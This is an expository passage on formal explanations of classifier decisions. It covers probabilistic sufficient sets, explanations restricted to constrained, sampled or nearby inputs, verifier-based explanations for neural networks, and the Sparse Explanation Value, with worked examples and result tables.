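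For exact explanations of decision trees, the greedy method in the previous section finds a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible. Kozachinskiy's theorem rules out a comparable guarantee for explanations that allow exceptions.

Arenas and colleagues also show how to find a smallest δ-sufficient set in polynomial time when every subtree has only a few features in common with the rest of the tree. We can then solve the problem almost separately for each subtree and combine the results. For other trees, they suggest using a SAT solver on a formula that adds up the shares of the leaves in binary.

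### Linear models and a random threshold

For a linear model, the search is easy and only the probability is hard to compute. Give each feature a score, which is the size of its weight, with a plus sign if the feature's value helps the decision and a minus sign if it hurts. With fair coin tosses for the free features, the best set of $k$ features is always the $k$ with the highest scores. In the five-feature model the scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1, so we add features in the order 1, 3, 4:

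| Features fixed | Score of the last one added | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 1/4 |
| 1 | 5 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 7/8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 |

A smallest set for $\delta = 0.8$ is therefore {1,3}. The features with negative scores do not lower the probability in this order, because it is already 1 when we reach them.

Computing these probabilities exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the assignments that make a logical formula true. They are simple to estimate, since about 26,500 random completions give an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 99% confidence, however many features there are. But such an estimate can't show whether the true probability is above or below $\delta$ if the two differ only in the thirtieth decimal place. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this problem by not requiring the threshold to be exactly $\delta$.

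1. Draw a threshold $\delta^*$ at random between $\delta - \varepsilon$ and $\delta + \varepsilon$.
2. Sort the features by score.
3. Use binary search to find the smallest $k$ for which the top $k$ features reach the probability $\delta^*$, estimating each probability by sampling.
4. Return $\delta^*$ and those $k$ features.

With 500 features, binary search checks only about nine probabilities. A random threshold is unlikely to be very close to any of them, so the estimates are usually accurate enough to tell whether each one is above or below the threshold. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the result is a smallest $\delta^*$-sufficient set. The running time is proportional to $d/(\varepsilon^2\gamma^2)$, apart from logarithmic factors.

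A bank that has promised at least 95% can draw the threshold from the range 0.95 to 0.96, so the explanation meets the promise whenever the algorithm succeeds. If it draws from the range 0.94 to 0.95 instead, the explanation is never longer than the smallest 0.95-sufficient set, but it may fall slightly short of 95%.

According to its inventors, this algorithm makes linear models the first kind of classifier with such a guarantee. Kozachinskiy's theorem implies that trees cannot have one. In practice the algorithm is still slow. With 500 features, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the sample-size formula gives more than a hundred million samples for each step of the binary search. An ordinary estimate with far fewer samples would presumably work well on most decisions, but it would have no proven guarantee.

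The sorting step also depends on each feature being a fair coin toss. If one feature has a large weight but 99.9% of people share the applicant's value for it, fixing that feature hardly changes the probability, and a feature with a smaller weight that varies more may be a better choice. Subercaseaux and colleagues say that their method does not extend straightforwardly to features with different probabilities.

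### A guarantee for most decisions of any classifier

Blanc and colleagues give an algorithm that works for any classifier with 0/1 features, even one we can run but not inspect. It avoids the hardness results because it may fail on some inputs, and because its explanations need to be short only relative to the classifier's average certificate complexity $\bar{C}$, not relative to the best explanation for the given input. $\bar{C}$ is the size of the smallest exact explanation, averaged over all inputs.

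For a random input, with probability at least $1-\eta$, the algorithm returns a $(1-\varepsilon)$-sufficient set of size polynomial in $\bar{C}$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\eta$. Its running time is polynomial in these quantities and the number of features.

If most of a classifier's decisions have short exact explanations, the bound on explanation size does not depend on the number of features.

The algorithm constructs only the path that the instance would follow in a decision tree that imitates the classifier. At each step, it picks the feature to test that, once fixed, lowers the noise sensitivity most on average. **Noise sensitivity** is the probability that the class changes when we take a random input and re-randomise each feature with some small probability $p$. The algorithm stops at a set depth, uses random sampling to check whether the features on the path are $(1-\varepsilon)$-sufficient,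 and reports failure if they are not.

Choosing features by noise sensitivity can work where choosing them by class probability fails. Anchors adds whichever feature most increases the estimated probability of the same class. Suppose the classifier returns the parity of two features among a thousand. Fixing any single feature leaves the probability at 1/2, so Anchors cannot distinguish the two relevant features from the other 998 and may add hundreds of irrelevant ones. With $p = 0.1$, the noise sensitivity is 0.095. Fixing either relevant feature reduces it to 0.05, while fixing any other leaves it unchanged, so the algorithm of Blanc and colleagues picks the two relevant features first.

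The proof that a shallow tree exists uses a theorem Clifford Smyth proved in 2002. An earlier section showed that if *every* decision has an exact explanation of at most $k$ features, some tree of depth $k^2$ computes the classifier. Smyth's theorem is a version of that result for averages. It implies that a tree of depth proportional to $\bar{C}^2/\varepsilon^9$ agrees with the classifier on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

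These powers make the guaranteed size too large to be useful. Multiplying out the bounds in the proof gives a size of about $\bar{C}^6 (1/\varepsilon)^{30}$, multiplied by a similar power of $1/\eta$. For a classifier with $\bar{C} = 2$, and with both $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ at 10%, this is more than $10^{58}$ features, before any constant factors. The theorem still shows that the size need not grow with the total number of features. The algorithm may also return far shorter explanations than the bound suggests, but Blanc and colleagues report no experiments.

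The theorem also allows the algorithm to fail on a small fraction of inputs, which can include every input that gets a rare decision. Suppose a bank approves only applicants who pass all of 20 checks. Then $\bar{C}$ is 1.00002 and only about one input in a million gets an approval, so the algorithm could fail on every approval and still satisfy the theorem.

The proof assumes that the features are fair coin tosses. Blanc and colleagues do not think this assumption is necessary and attribute it to the tree-learning method they build on. Smyth's theorem holds for any independent features.

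### Averaging over all inputs

Bassan and colleagues showed in 2026 that the deletion algorithm works again if we ask about the classifier as a whole. They call a set $S$ *globally* δ-sufficient if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\Pr_{z}\big[\kappa(z) = \kappa(x)\ \big|\ z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big]\Big] \ge \delta.$$

In other words, if we pick one person at random, and then a second at random from everyone who matches the first on the features in $S$, the two get the same decision with probability at least $\delta$.

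This average never falls when we add a feature. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the people in some group get "yes". Two random members get the same decision with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 0.5 if half the group get "yes". Adding a feature to $S$ splits the group, for instance into two halves with 30% and 70% "yes". The probability in each half is then 0.58. One part can be more mixed than the whole group was, but the average probability over the parts can't be lower than it was for the whole group.

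The three-feature classifier on which the deletion algorithm got stuck shows the difference. It returns "no" when exactly two features are 1.

| Features fixed | Probability for the input (1,1,1) | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| any one | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| any two | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

As features are added, the left-hand probabilities fall before they rise, while the averages only rise. So if removing any single feature from a globally δ-sufficient set would make it insufficient, removing several would too, and deleting features one at a time ends with a minimal set. For a decision tree with independent features, this procedure takes polynomial time.

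It also takes polynomial time for *any* polynomial-time classifier, including neural networks, if we draw the inputs from a fixed dataset, because we can then compute the average by comparing the rows with one another. But finding a minimal δ-sufficient set for a single decision remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even when the inputs come from a dataset.

The dataset version has a weakness in its definition. If the data list incomes to the nearest dollar and no two applicants have the same income, each group of "people who agree on income" contains only one person. Income alone then gets a perfect score, even if the model ignores it.

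A global set does not explain a particular decision, whatever the distribution, because it consists of features without values, such as "income and debts". It is more like a list of the features that matter to the model than a reason an applicant could check. A global set with a high average can also be useless to a particular person. In the example with 20 checks, two random applicants get the same decision with probability 0.999998 because almost everybody fails. The empty set is therefore an excellent global explanation, but it does not help the rare applicant who passes understand why.

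The global set is not unique either. For some classifiers with $n$ features, the number of minimal sets grows like $2^n/\sqrt{n}$, so the order of deletion matters here as much as it does for exact explanations.

### Whose probability?

Whether a set is δ-sufficient depends on how likely each input is assumed to be, whereas a sufficient set needs no such assumption because it holds for every possible input. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a 0.95-sufficient explanation of a rejected loan as one where "95% of applicants with such a profile would also get rejected". Under their definition, the 95% refers to combinations of feature values chosen by coin tosses, so it would apply to real applicants only if their feature values were distributed the same way.

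Dependence between features can greatly change how often an explanation holds. In the linear model with 1,000 features, if the first feature is fixed and the other 999 are independent, the chance of an exception is below one in $10^{54}$. Suppose instead that the other 999 always agree with one another, though each is still 1 half the time. Then half the time they are all 0, the score is 1,000 and the class is "no", so the probability of "yes" falls to 1/2.

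The same can happen with ordinary data. A bank might decline anyone who has defaulted before unless ten other answers on the form are all "yes". If those answers were fair, independent coin tosses, a past default alone would explain a rejection with a probability of 99.9%, because only one combination in 1,024 is all "yes". But if the ten questions all concern steady employment, perhaps 40% of applicants who have defaulted would answer "yes" to all of them. The explanation would then hold for only 60% of those applicants.

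This suggests using the real distribution, but Wäldchen and colleagues warn that it can hide what a classifier is doing. They imagine a classifier that is supposed to recognise boats but actually recognises water. If we fix the pixels of the boat and fill in the rest as it would look in real photographs, the filled-in part will contain water, so the classifier will still output "boat" and the boat will look like the reason for the decision. If we fill in the rest with random pixels instead, the output stays the same only if we fix the water, which reveals the fault.

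The right distribution depends on the question. An applicant who wants to know how the bank treats similar people needs the distribution of real applicants. An engineer who wants to know which pixels the classifier uses needs a distribution that breaks the usual connections between features, even though it produces unrealistic images. Readers can't tell which question a percentage answers unless the distribution is stated too.

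### What the exceptions cost

A δ-sufficient set that has exceptions is consistent with both an approval and a rejection, so a bank could still give Clive and Bessie the same reasons for opposite decisions, which exact explanations were meant to prevent. Unlike heuristics such as LIME, a δ-sufficient set comes with a computed value or a bound for how common the exceptions are.

A δ-sufficient set may well be enough to describe how a classifier usually behaves. An exact explanation of an image has to include pixels from every region where a small alteration could change the class. Random pixels would hardly ever produce such an alteration, so a δ-sufficient set can leave those regions out and consist mostly of pixels from the object. This omission is a serious problem if deliberate attacks are a concern, because an attacker looks for the inputs that random sampling misses.

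A rejected applicant is in a similar position. If the explanation holds for 95% of the matching inputs, the other 5% are approved for a loan, and those may interest the applicant more than the explanation does. Sampling matching inputs until one is approved takes about 20 tries on average, so a bank that gives a 95% explanation could easily include an exception with it.

Allowing exceptions may shorten an explanation very little. In the comparison on monotonic classifiers, exact explanations were hardly longer than those from Anchors. The reduction was much larger on the binarized networks, but cutting an explanation of 500 pixels by two thirds would still leave more than 160.

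## Explanations limited to possible, sampled or nearby inputs

An explanation can be shorter if it allows exceptions, or if it must hold without exception but only for some inputs. An exact explanation must hold for every combination of feature values, including impossible ones such as a 20-year-old applicant with 40 years in the same job. In image classification, nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static. An explanation may include a feature only because of inputs like these, which the classifier will never receive. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the "uncontrollable size" of exact explanations, which is partly due to such inputs.

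Let $D$ be the set of inputs considered. A set of features is sufficient on $D$ if every input in $D$ that matches the instance on those features gets the same class as the instance. Removing inputs from $D$ can only remove counterexamples, so every sufficient set stays sufficient and the shortest explanation cannot get longer. The deletion algorithm still returns a minimal explanation, and the duality with contrastive sets still holds, because the proofs work for any $D$ that contains the instance. Restricting $D$ does change how hard it is to test sufficiency and how useful the guarantee is.

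### Leaving out impossible inputs

Cooper and Amgoud study explanations when we know which combinations of feature values are impossible. In one of their examples, a classifier has two features, whether a person is a woman and whether the person is pregnant. It returns "yes" if either is true, and the only constraint is that men cannot be pregnant.

| Woman | Pregnant | Class |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
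| no | yes | (impossible) |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes |

Suppose a classifier answers "no" for a man who is not pregnant. If all four combinations of sex and pregnancy count as possible inputs, the explanation needs both features, because a pregnant man would get "yes". If we rule out pregnant men, being a man is enough to explain the "no".

A classifier's "yes" for a pregnant woman has two minimal explanations: that she is a woman and that she is pregnant. The second is redundant because the first already covers everyone who is pregnant.

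Constraints can also make an explanation misleading. Suppose the classifier instead returns "yes" to everyone who is not pregnant and ignores gender. For a man, "is a man" is then a minimal explanation of the "yes", because no man is pregnant. Being a man does guarantee a "yes", but the classifier never uses gender.

A single decision can have a huge number of explanations of this kind. Suppose a classifier returns the value of one feature, and in every possible input that feature is 1 exactly when at least 50 of 100 other features are 1. When all the features are 1, the natural explanation is the one feature the classifier uses. But any 50 of the other features also form a minimal explanation, so there are about $10^{29}$ more.

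Cooper and Amgoud address this by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies. They discard an explanation if another covers the same inputs and more. In the last example, this leaves only the feature that the classifier uses, and for the pregnant woman it leaves "is a woman". If several explanations cover exactly the same inputs, one can represent them all.

The explanation with the widest coverage is not always the shortest. If a bank lends to every employed adult, "is a police officer" explains an approval with one feature, since every police officer is both employed and an adult. "Is employed and is an adult" is longer but has wider coverage, and the applicant learns much more about the bank's rule from it.

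### The cost of constraints

Constraints on which inputs are possible can make even a trivial classifier hard to explain. Suppose the classifier returns the value of $x_1$, and an input is possible only if $x_1 = 0$ or a complicated logical formula about the other features is true. For an input with $x_1 = 0$, the empty set explains the "no" exactly when no possible input has $x_1 = 1$, which means the formula can never be true. Deciding this is co-NP-complete. The fast algorithms for linear models and trees therefore extend to constrained inputs only if the constraints are simple too.

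For classifiers in general, the sufficiency test is already co-NP-complete without constraints, and adding constraints that we can check quickly does not move it to a higher class. Comparing coverage leads to a harder class of problem. Cooper and Amgoud prove that deciding whether a sufficient set has maximal coverage is complete for $\Pi_2^p$, which is $\Sigma_2^p$ with "yes" and "no" swapped. This test has to consider every rival explanation and check whether each one is sufficient. Finding an explanation with maximal coverage takes at most one maximal-coverage test per feature, because the search can start from any sufficient set and repeatedly move to a rival that covers more.

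Their paper is purely theoretical, so it does not measure how much shorter constraints make the explanations of trained classifiers. The reduction can be small. In the earlier example where features came in pairs and most inputs were impossible, explaining a "no" still required half of all the features.

Someone also has to write down the constraints, which is feasible for a loan form. But nobody can list the conditions that make a grid of pixels look like a photograph.

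### Checking only a sample

A dataset avoids this problem, because every row in it is an input that has occurred. If $D$ consists of the rows of a dataset, we can test whether a set of features is sufficient by searching for a row that has another class but agrees with the instance on all of those features. The set is sufficient if there is no such row. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, point out that the time this test takes grows in proportion to the size of the sample, for any classifier. The test uses only the class of each row, so it works on a neural network, a random forest or a model that its owner keeps secret.

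With $n$ features and $r$ rows, one test takes about $nr$ steps, so the deletion algorithm takes about $n^2r$. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) reduced this to about $nr$, roughly the time needed to read the data. With 250 features and a million rows, that is 250 million steps instead of 62.5 billion.

Their algorithm first compares the instance with every row of a different class. For each row, the features on which the two differ form a contrastive set. A counter for each set records how many of its features the explanation still contains. Removing a feature lowers the counter of every set that includes it. If a counter reaches 0, the explanation no longer hits that set, so the algorithm puts the feature back and restores the counters.

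We can try this on the function $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4)$ from the section on trees, with a sample of six inputs that Cooper and Amgoud use. The instance is (1,1,1,1), which gets "yes". Three rows of the sample get "no":

- (0,1,0,0), which differs from the instance on {1,3,4}
- (0,1,0,1), which differs on {1,3}
- (0,1,1,0), which differs on {1,4}

If the algorithm tries the features in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, the counters change as follows.

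| Feature to remove | Counters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3, 2, 2 | |
| 4 | 2, 2, 1 | remove |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | remove |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | remove |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | keep |

The result is {1}, but $x_1 = 1$ does not guarantee a "yes" from this classifier, since (1,0,0,0) gets "no". The set {1} passes only because the sample has no row with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$.

Finding a smallest explanation remains hard. In the interpreter-hiring problem, a dataset with one row per language gives the same contrastive sets as the tree did, and Marques-Silva and his co-authors prove that the question is NP-complete. But there is at most one contrastive set per row, so a MaxSAT solver can start from the complete list instead of discovering the sets one at a time.

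They tested the algorithms on 30 public datasets with 10 to 250 features and between 1,000 and over a million rows. Finding one minimal explanation took at most 71 seconds, and finding a smallest one took at most 67. These times assume that the list of minimal contrastive sets has already been computed. Computing it took more than 250 seconds for only seven datasets, but nearly nine hours in the worst case. The counters also work without that list.

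### How short the explanations on a sample are

In *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026) measured explanation lengths. They trained random forests on 35 datasets with 5 to 1,617 features, explained ten decisions from each, and used up to 10,000 rows as the sample. Their method, CovAXp, starts with an empty explanation and adds features, preferring those that separate the instance from many of the remaining rows of other classes. It backtracks when a new feature would make an earlier one redundant. The table covers the 322 decisions for which all the compared methods finished.

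| Method | Average features | Most features | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest explanation, with a SAT solver | 2.36 | 6 | 1.36 s | 216 s |
| CovAXp | 2.48 | 7 | 0.11 s | 1.07 s |
| Counter algorithm from 2025 | 3.44 | 11 | 0.15 s | 2.1 s |
| Anchors | 4.16 | 54 | 62 s | 600 s |

An explanation that only has to hold on a sample can be short even when the classifier has no short explanations over all inputs. For example, suppose a classifier computes the parity of 1,000 features and the sample contains 10,000 random inputs. For any 20 features chosen in advance, the expected number of sampled inputs that match the instance on all 20 but have the other class is about $5{,}000/2^{20}$, or 0.005. The 20 features are therefore almost certainly sufficient on the sample, although half of all inputs that match the instance on them get the other class.

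The explanations of the random forests' decisions were probably better than the one in the parity example, which usually covers only the row it explains. The smallest ones covered on average 10% of the rows with the same class, and no sampled rows of another class. This is some evidence of a real pattern, but it is weaker than it looks because the algorithm searched the same sample for explanations without exceptions.

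Explanations that only have to hold on a sample can also contradict each other. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that decides whether an animal is a mammal, and explains its decision for a mouse by "feeds its young on milk" and for an eagle by "lays eggs". Both explanations are sufficient on a dataset without a platypus, but a platypus has both features, so the explanations imply opposite classes for it.

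Contrastive sets found in a sample, however, remain valid as data are added, provided the sample's classes are the classifier's own outputs. Each set comes from an input that the classifier puts in another class, and more data cannot change that. Extra rows can only add contrastive sets, so the smallest explanation cannot shrink. Its size on a sample is therefore a lower bound on its size over all inputs. For example, if explaining a decision takes at least 40 features on a dataset, no exact explanation has fewer than 40.

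### Explanations that more data cannot overturn

*Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, 2026) proves that an explanation from a sample is certain to hold for all inputs exactly when the sample contains every input the explanation covers. If even one covered input is missing, some classifier matches the whole sample but gives that input another class.

This means an explanation can be checked by counting. If it leaves ten yes-or-no features free, it covers $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ inputs, and the sample must contain all of them with the right class. A sample of 10,000 rows can therefore justify leaving out at most 13 yes-or-no features, so an explanation for a form with 50 such questions would include at least 37 of them.

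| Dataset | Features | Rows | Average size of the smallest certain explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 16 | 59 | 14.98 |
| Chess endgames | 36 | 3,196 | 33.68 |
| Cars | 6 | 1,728 | 2.10 |

The car dataset contains every possible combination of its features, so the explanations computed from it are exact. For the other two datasets, the explanations are almost as long as the input. These explanations are quick to compute, and even finding the smallest one takes only polynomial time. For every certain explanation, the sample contains a row that agrees with the instance on exactly the features in the explanation. We can therefore find all certain explanations by checking one candidate per row.

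A bank that can run its own classifier can avoid this limit by querying inputs that are missing from the sample. But to be certain of an explanation that leaves 40 features free, it would again have to run the classifier on a trillion inputs, unless it used a proof based on the model's internal structure.

### Only small changes

For neural networks, proofs that cover the full range of every feature still take a long time to compute. The basic method is still that of Ignatiev and colleagues (2018), who passed each sufficiency test to a solver. Two recent papers make it faster. In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) first compute a rough interval for the output of each neuron. If the intervals prove that the class cannot change, the method removes the feature without calling the solver. Otherwise, it uses the intervals to simplify the solver's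 problem. This cut the time by up to 89%. In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) split a feature's range into parts and use, for each part, a simpler network that gives the same outputs there. This cut the time by up to about 40% on deeper networks, but on small ones the extra work often took longer than the time it saved.

Most work on larger networks instead restricts how far the free features can move. An input counts only if no feature differs from the instance by more than a radius $\varepsilon$, so

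$$D = \{x : \max_i |x_i - v_i| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Researchers call a set that is sufficient on this $D$ a distance-restricted explanation or a robust explanation. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ allows each free pixel to become lighter or darker by up to 5% of the full range, a change that is hard to see.

Testing sufficiency now means checking whether small changes to some of the pixels can alter the class. This property is called local robustness, and researchers on neural network verification had already built programs to check it. An exact verifier splits the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU neuron outputs 0 or passes its sum on. Once this is fixed for every neuron, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. A faster kind of verifier only computes bounds on the output, and its result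 is inconclusive unless the bounds prove that the original class always scores highest.

### The deletion algorithm with a verifier

VeriX (Wu et al., 2023) runs the deletion algorithm and uses an exact verifier to test sufficiency. Its successor, VeriX+, uses binary search to test pixels in batches, which takes fewer verifier calls.

In practice, the verifier often times out. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) shows the effect on a small network that diagnoses breast cancer from nine features, with $\varepsilon = 0.6$. The usual procedure treats a timeout like a counterexample and fixes the feature. The paper's variant also keeps the feature in the explanation, but marks it as unknown and still lets it vary in later tests.

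| Feature | Usual procedure | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | free | free |
| 6 | counterexample, keep | counterexample, keep |
| 7 | timeout, keep | timeout, mark as unknown |
| 8 | free | counterexample, keep |
| 9 | timeout, keep | counterexample, keep |

The usual explanation, {6,7,9}, is sufficient within the radius but may not be minimal, because features 7 and 9 may not be needed. The variant's explanation, {6,7,8,9}, is longer, but it separates the features for which the verifier found a counterexample from the one on which it reached no answer.

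That distinction matters more for large networks. De Palma and colleagues explain the classification of one handwritten digit by a network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, using $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The usual explanation covers so much of the image that they call it too coarse to be meaningful. In their variant, the pixels with a counterexample make up a small part of the image and suggest how the digit could turn into another one.

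### Freeing many pixels at once

Sometimes we can free either of two pixels, but not both. If a classifier returns $x_1 \vee x_2$ and both are 1, either one can vary without changing the output, but if both vary, the output can become 0. The deletion algorithm therefore has to consider pixels one at a time. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to free whole batches at once, using the same reasoning about margins and drops as for linear models.

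1. For every other class, compute a linear function of the pixels that is never less than that class's lead over the original class. The lead is negative as long as the original class wins.
2. From this function, read off the margin and the most that each pixel could reduce it.
3. Free a batch of pixels whose total reduction does not exceed the margin for any class.
4. Recompute the linear functions for the remaining pixels and repeat until no more can go.

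Sorting the pixels by their drops would give the largest batch if there were only two classes. With ten classes, each pixel has nine different drops, one for each margin, and finding the largest batch is NP-hard. FAME instead picks the pixel whose largest drop, as a fraction of the corresponding margin, is smallest. In a single round, its explanations averaged fewer than nine features longer than those from the best batch, and it ran roughly ten times faster.

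The linear functions are accurate only if few pixels change. FAME therefore limits how many additional pixels can vary in each round, which keeps the bounds tight enough to be useful.

Every explanation FAME finds is sufficient within the radius, because its bounds never underestimate how much the classifier's output can change. The explanation is minimal only in a weaker, "abstract" sense, meaning that the bounds cannot justify freeing any single further pixel, though an exact verifier might. To make it minimal in the ordinary sense, Boumazouza and colleagues run VeriX+ on the pixels FAME leaves.

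### Sizes and times on images

The comparison used handwritten digits with 784 pixels and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and traffic signs with 32 by 32 colour pixels and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Each table cell gives the average number of features in the explanation and the average time.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280, 14 s | 225, 9 s | 224, 14 s |
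| Digits, convolutional | 160, 57 s | 122, 6 s | 114, 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313, 56 s | 333, 5 s | 333, 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338, 185 s | 322, 7 s | 322, 138 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave shorter explanations on three. Its explanations were longer on the fourth, the fully connected network for traffic signs, although the paper says they are consistently smaller. On the convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME's explanations were shorter than the minimal ones from VeriX+ even before the exact step.

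These networks are small. The fully connected one for digits has 20 hidden neurons, about as many as the 2018 networks. When every pixel could take any value, explanations for the 2018 networks contained 64% of the pixels, compared with 29% to 36% here. The networks and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but restricting the inputs seems to shorten explanations considerably.

Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a ResNet, a deeper type of network, with five convolutional layers. It sorts the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and the radius was 2/255. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only about five of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds took 32 minutes on a powerful graphics processor and freed 476 pixels on average, leaving 548 in the explanation. The paper reports that the full method freed only 241 on average, which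 would leave 783. It does not explain why this number is lower, although the additional steps should free more pixels. Either way, the explanations contain more than half of the image on average, and their minimality is only abstract.

None of these explanations is short by a human standard. The best average in the table is 114 pixels, more than ten times the rule of thumb of nine features. A person might take in 114 pixels at a glance if they formed a recognisable shape, but the definition does not require this, and De Palma and colleagues judged their example unreadable as a picture.

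### How the size depends on the radius

A larger radius includes more inputs, so the smallest explanation never gets smaller as the radius $\varepsilon$ grows. For example, suppose a linear model adds up 100 features that range from 0 to 1 and returns "yes" if the sum is at least 90. When every feature is 1, the sum is 10 above the threshold. Each feature left out of the explanation can lower the sum by at most $\varepsilon$, so the explanation can leave out up to $10/\varepsilon$ features, or all 100 if $\varepsilon \le 0.1$.

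| Radius $\varepsilon$ | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the smallest explanation | 0 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 90 |

The explanation of this decision can be empty or contain 90% of the features, depending on the radius the researcher chooses. Its size rises steeply just above the radius at which the decision stops being robust, so two studies with slightly different radii may report very different sizes.

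Boumazouza and colleagues used one fixed radius for each dataset, so their results do not show this growth. They say that size is "inversely related" to $\varepsilon$ because larger radii give looser bounds. This seems backwards, since a verifier with looser bounds can free fewer pixels, which leaves a larger explanation.

If no change within the radius can alter a decision, its explanation is the empty set. The averages in the table on images exclude such decisions. They are more common in more robust networks, so a distance-restricted explanation is better understood as a list of the pixels that must stay fixed for the decision to be safe from small disturbances, which is useful to an engineer worried about noise or attacks.

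An explanation that covers only nearby inputs is much less useful to a rejected applicant. Suppose a bank tells Clive that his income and debts guarantee the rejection as long as his age changes by no more than two years. Bessie has the same income and debts but is ten years older, so the guarantee does not cover her, and the bank may approve her loan.

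## Short explanations of what would have to change

A rejected applicant may care more about what would have reversed the rejection than about what guaranteed it, and an explanation of what would have reversed it is often much shorter. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this to defend models that rely on many features in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*. They argue that applicants need decision sparsity, meaning that only a few features account for the decision in their case, and that ordinary models usually provide it even if they use every feature.

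### Counting changes from a reference

Their measure, the **Sparse Explanation Value** (SEV), compares the instance $v$ with a reference $r$, a typical input that gets the other class. In their experiments, the reference has the average value of each numerical feature and the most common value of each category. SEV has two versions:

$$\text{SEV}^- = \min\{|Y| : \kappa(r_Y, v_{\bar Y}) \neq \kappa(v)\}, \qquad \text{SEV}^+ = \min\{|S| : \kappa(v_S, r_{\bar S}) = \kappa(v)\}.$$

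Here $(r_Y, v_{\bar Y})$ is the input that takes the features in $Y$ from the reference and the rest from the instance. SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the applicant's features we have to replace with the reference's values to change the decision. SEV⁺ is the smallest number of the applicant's values we have to copy into the reference to produce the applicant's decision.

In the paper's loan example, the applicant rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has a high school education, and the model rates the risk as high. The reference applicant has a mortgage, wants $5,000 to $10,000, has a bachelor's degree and is rated low risk. Across the eight possible mixtures of their features, the model rates the risk as high if the loan is over $10,000, or if the person both rents and has only a high school education.

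SEV⁺ is 1, because giving the reference the larger loan is enough to make the risk high. SEV⁻ is 2. A smaller loan alone doesn't make the applicant's risk low, since the applicant still rents and has no degree, but a smaller loan with either a mortgage or a degree does.

### How few changes ordinary models need

Sun and colleagues trained boosted trees, a neural network and two kinds of linear model on six public datasets. On five of them, the average SEV⁻ was between 1.1 and 1.8 for every model. On the sixth, a home-equity loan dataset called FICO with 23 features, the averages ranged from about 2.5 for a linear model to 3.6 for boosted trees.

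The models did not need to be sparse for their explanations to be short. On the Adult income dataset, one linear model gave 88% of its features a weight of zero and had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95. The other used almost all its features, and its average was only slightly higher, at 2.30.

Using a typical input as the reference also avoids some absurd advice. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the researchers compared SEV⁻ with DiCE, a popular program that looks for changes to an input that would change its predicted class. For one person, DiCE's explanation was that the prediction would be more favourable with five juvenile crimes instead of one, while the SEV⁻ explanation was one prior crime instead of two.

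### Training for fewer changes

A count of changes is not a smooth function of the model's weights, so gradient-based training can't minimise it directly. Sun and colleagues instead penalise decisions that no single change would reverse. If $g$ is the model's estimated probability of the class they want to explain, and $n^+$ training inputs get that class, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n^+}\sum_{i=1}^{n^+} \max\Big(\min_j\, g\big(v^{(i)} \text{ with feature } j \text{ set to } r_j\big),\ 0.5\Big).$$

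For each input, this finds the single replacement that lowers the probability most. If the resulting probability is below 0.5, the decision has changed, and lowering the probability further has no benefit. The full training objective also rewards accuracy and penalises the model for misclassifying the reference. The table shows the effect on the linear model that uses nearly all its features.

| Dataset | Features | SEV⁻ before | SEV⁻ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
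|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 14 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 85% | 84% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 7 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 68% | 65% |
| MIMIC-III (deaths in hospital) | 14 | 1.16 | 1.06 | 89% | 89% |
| German credit | 20 | 1.75 | 1.04 | 73% | 75% |
| FICO (home-equity loans) | 23 | 2.76 | 1.14 | 71% | 68% |
| Diabetes (return to hospital) | 33 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 62% | 56% |

Accuracy fell by three points on two of these datasets and by six on another, although the paper says that SEV can fall "with no loss in performance". A follow-up paper by three of the same researchers reports smaller losses. In that paper, the linear model for the diabetes data kept its accuracy of 62% with an average SEV⁻ of 1.07, and the linear model for FICO lost about one point of accuracy.

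A bank may also want to exclude from explanations any features that an applicant can't change. When Sun and colleagues excluded age and sex on COMPAS, they found that for 34% of the linear model's decisions, no permitted change could reverse the outcome. Training with the same restriction reduced this share to 3%, and accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. They warn that such restrictions can hide a model's biases, because an excluded feature never appears in an explanation even if the model relies on it.

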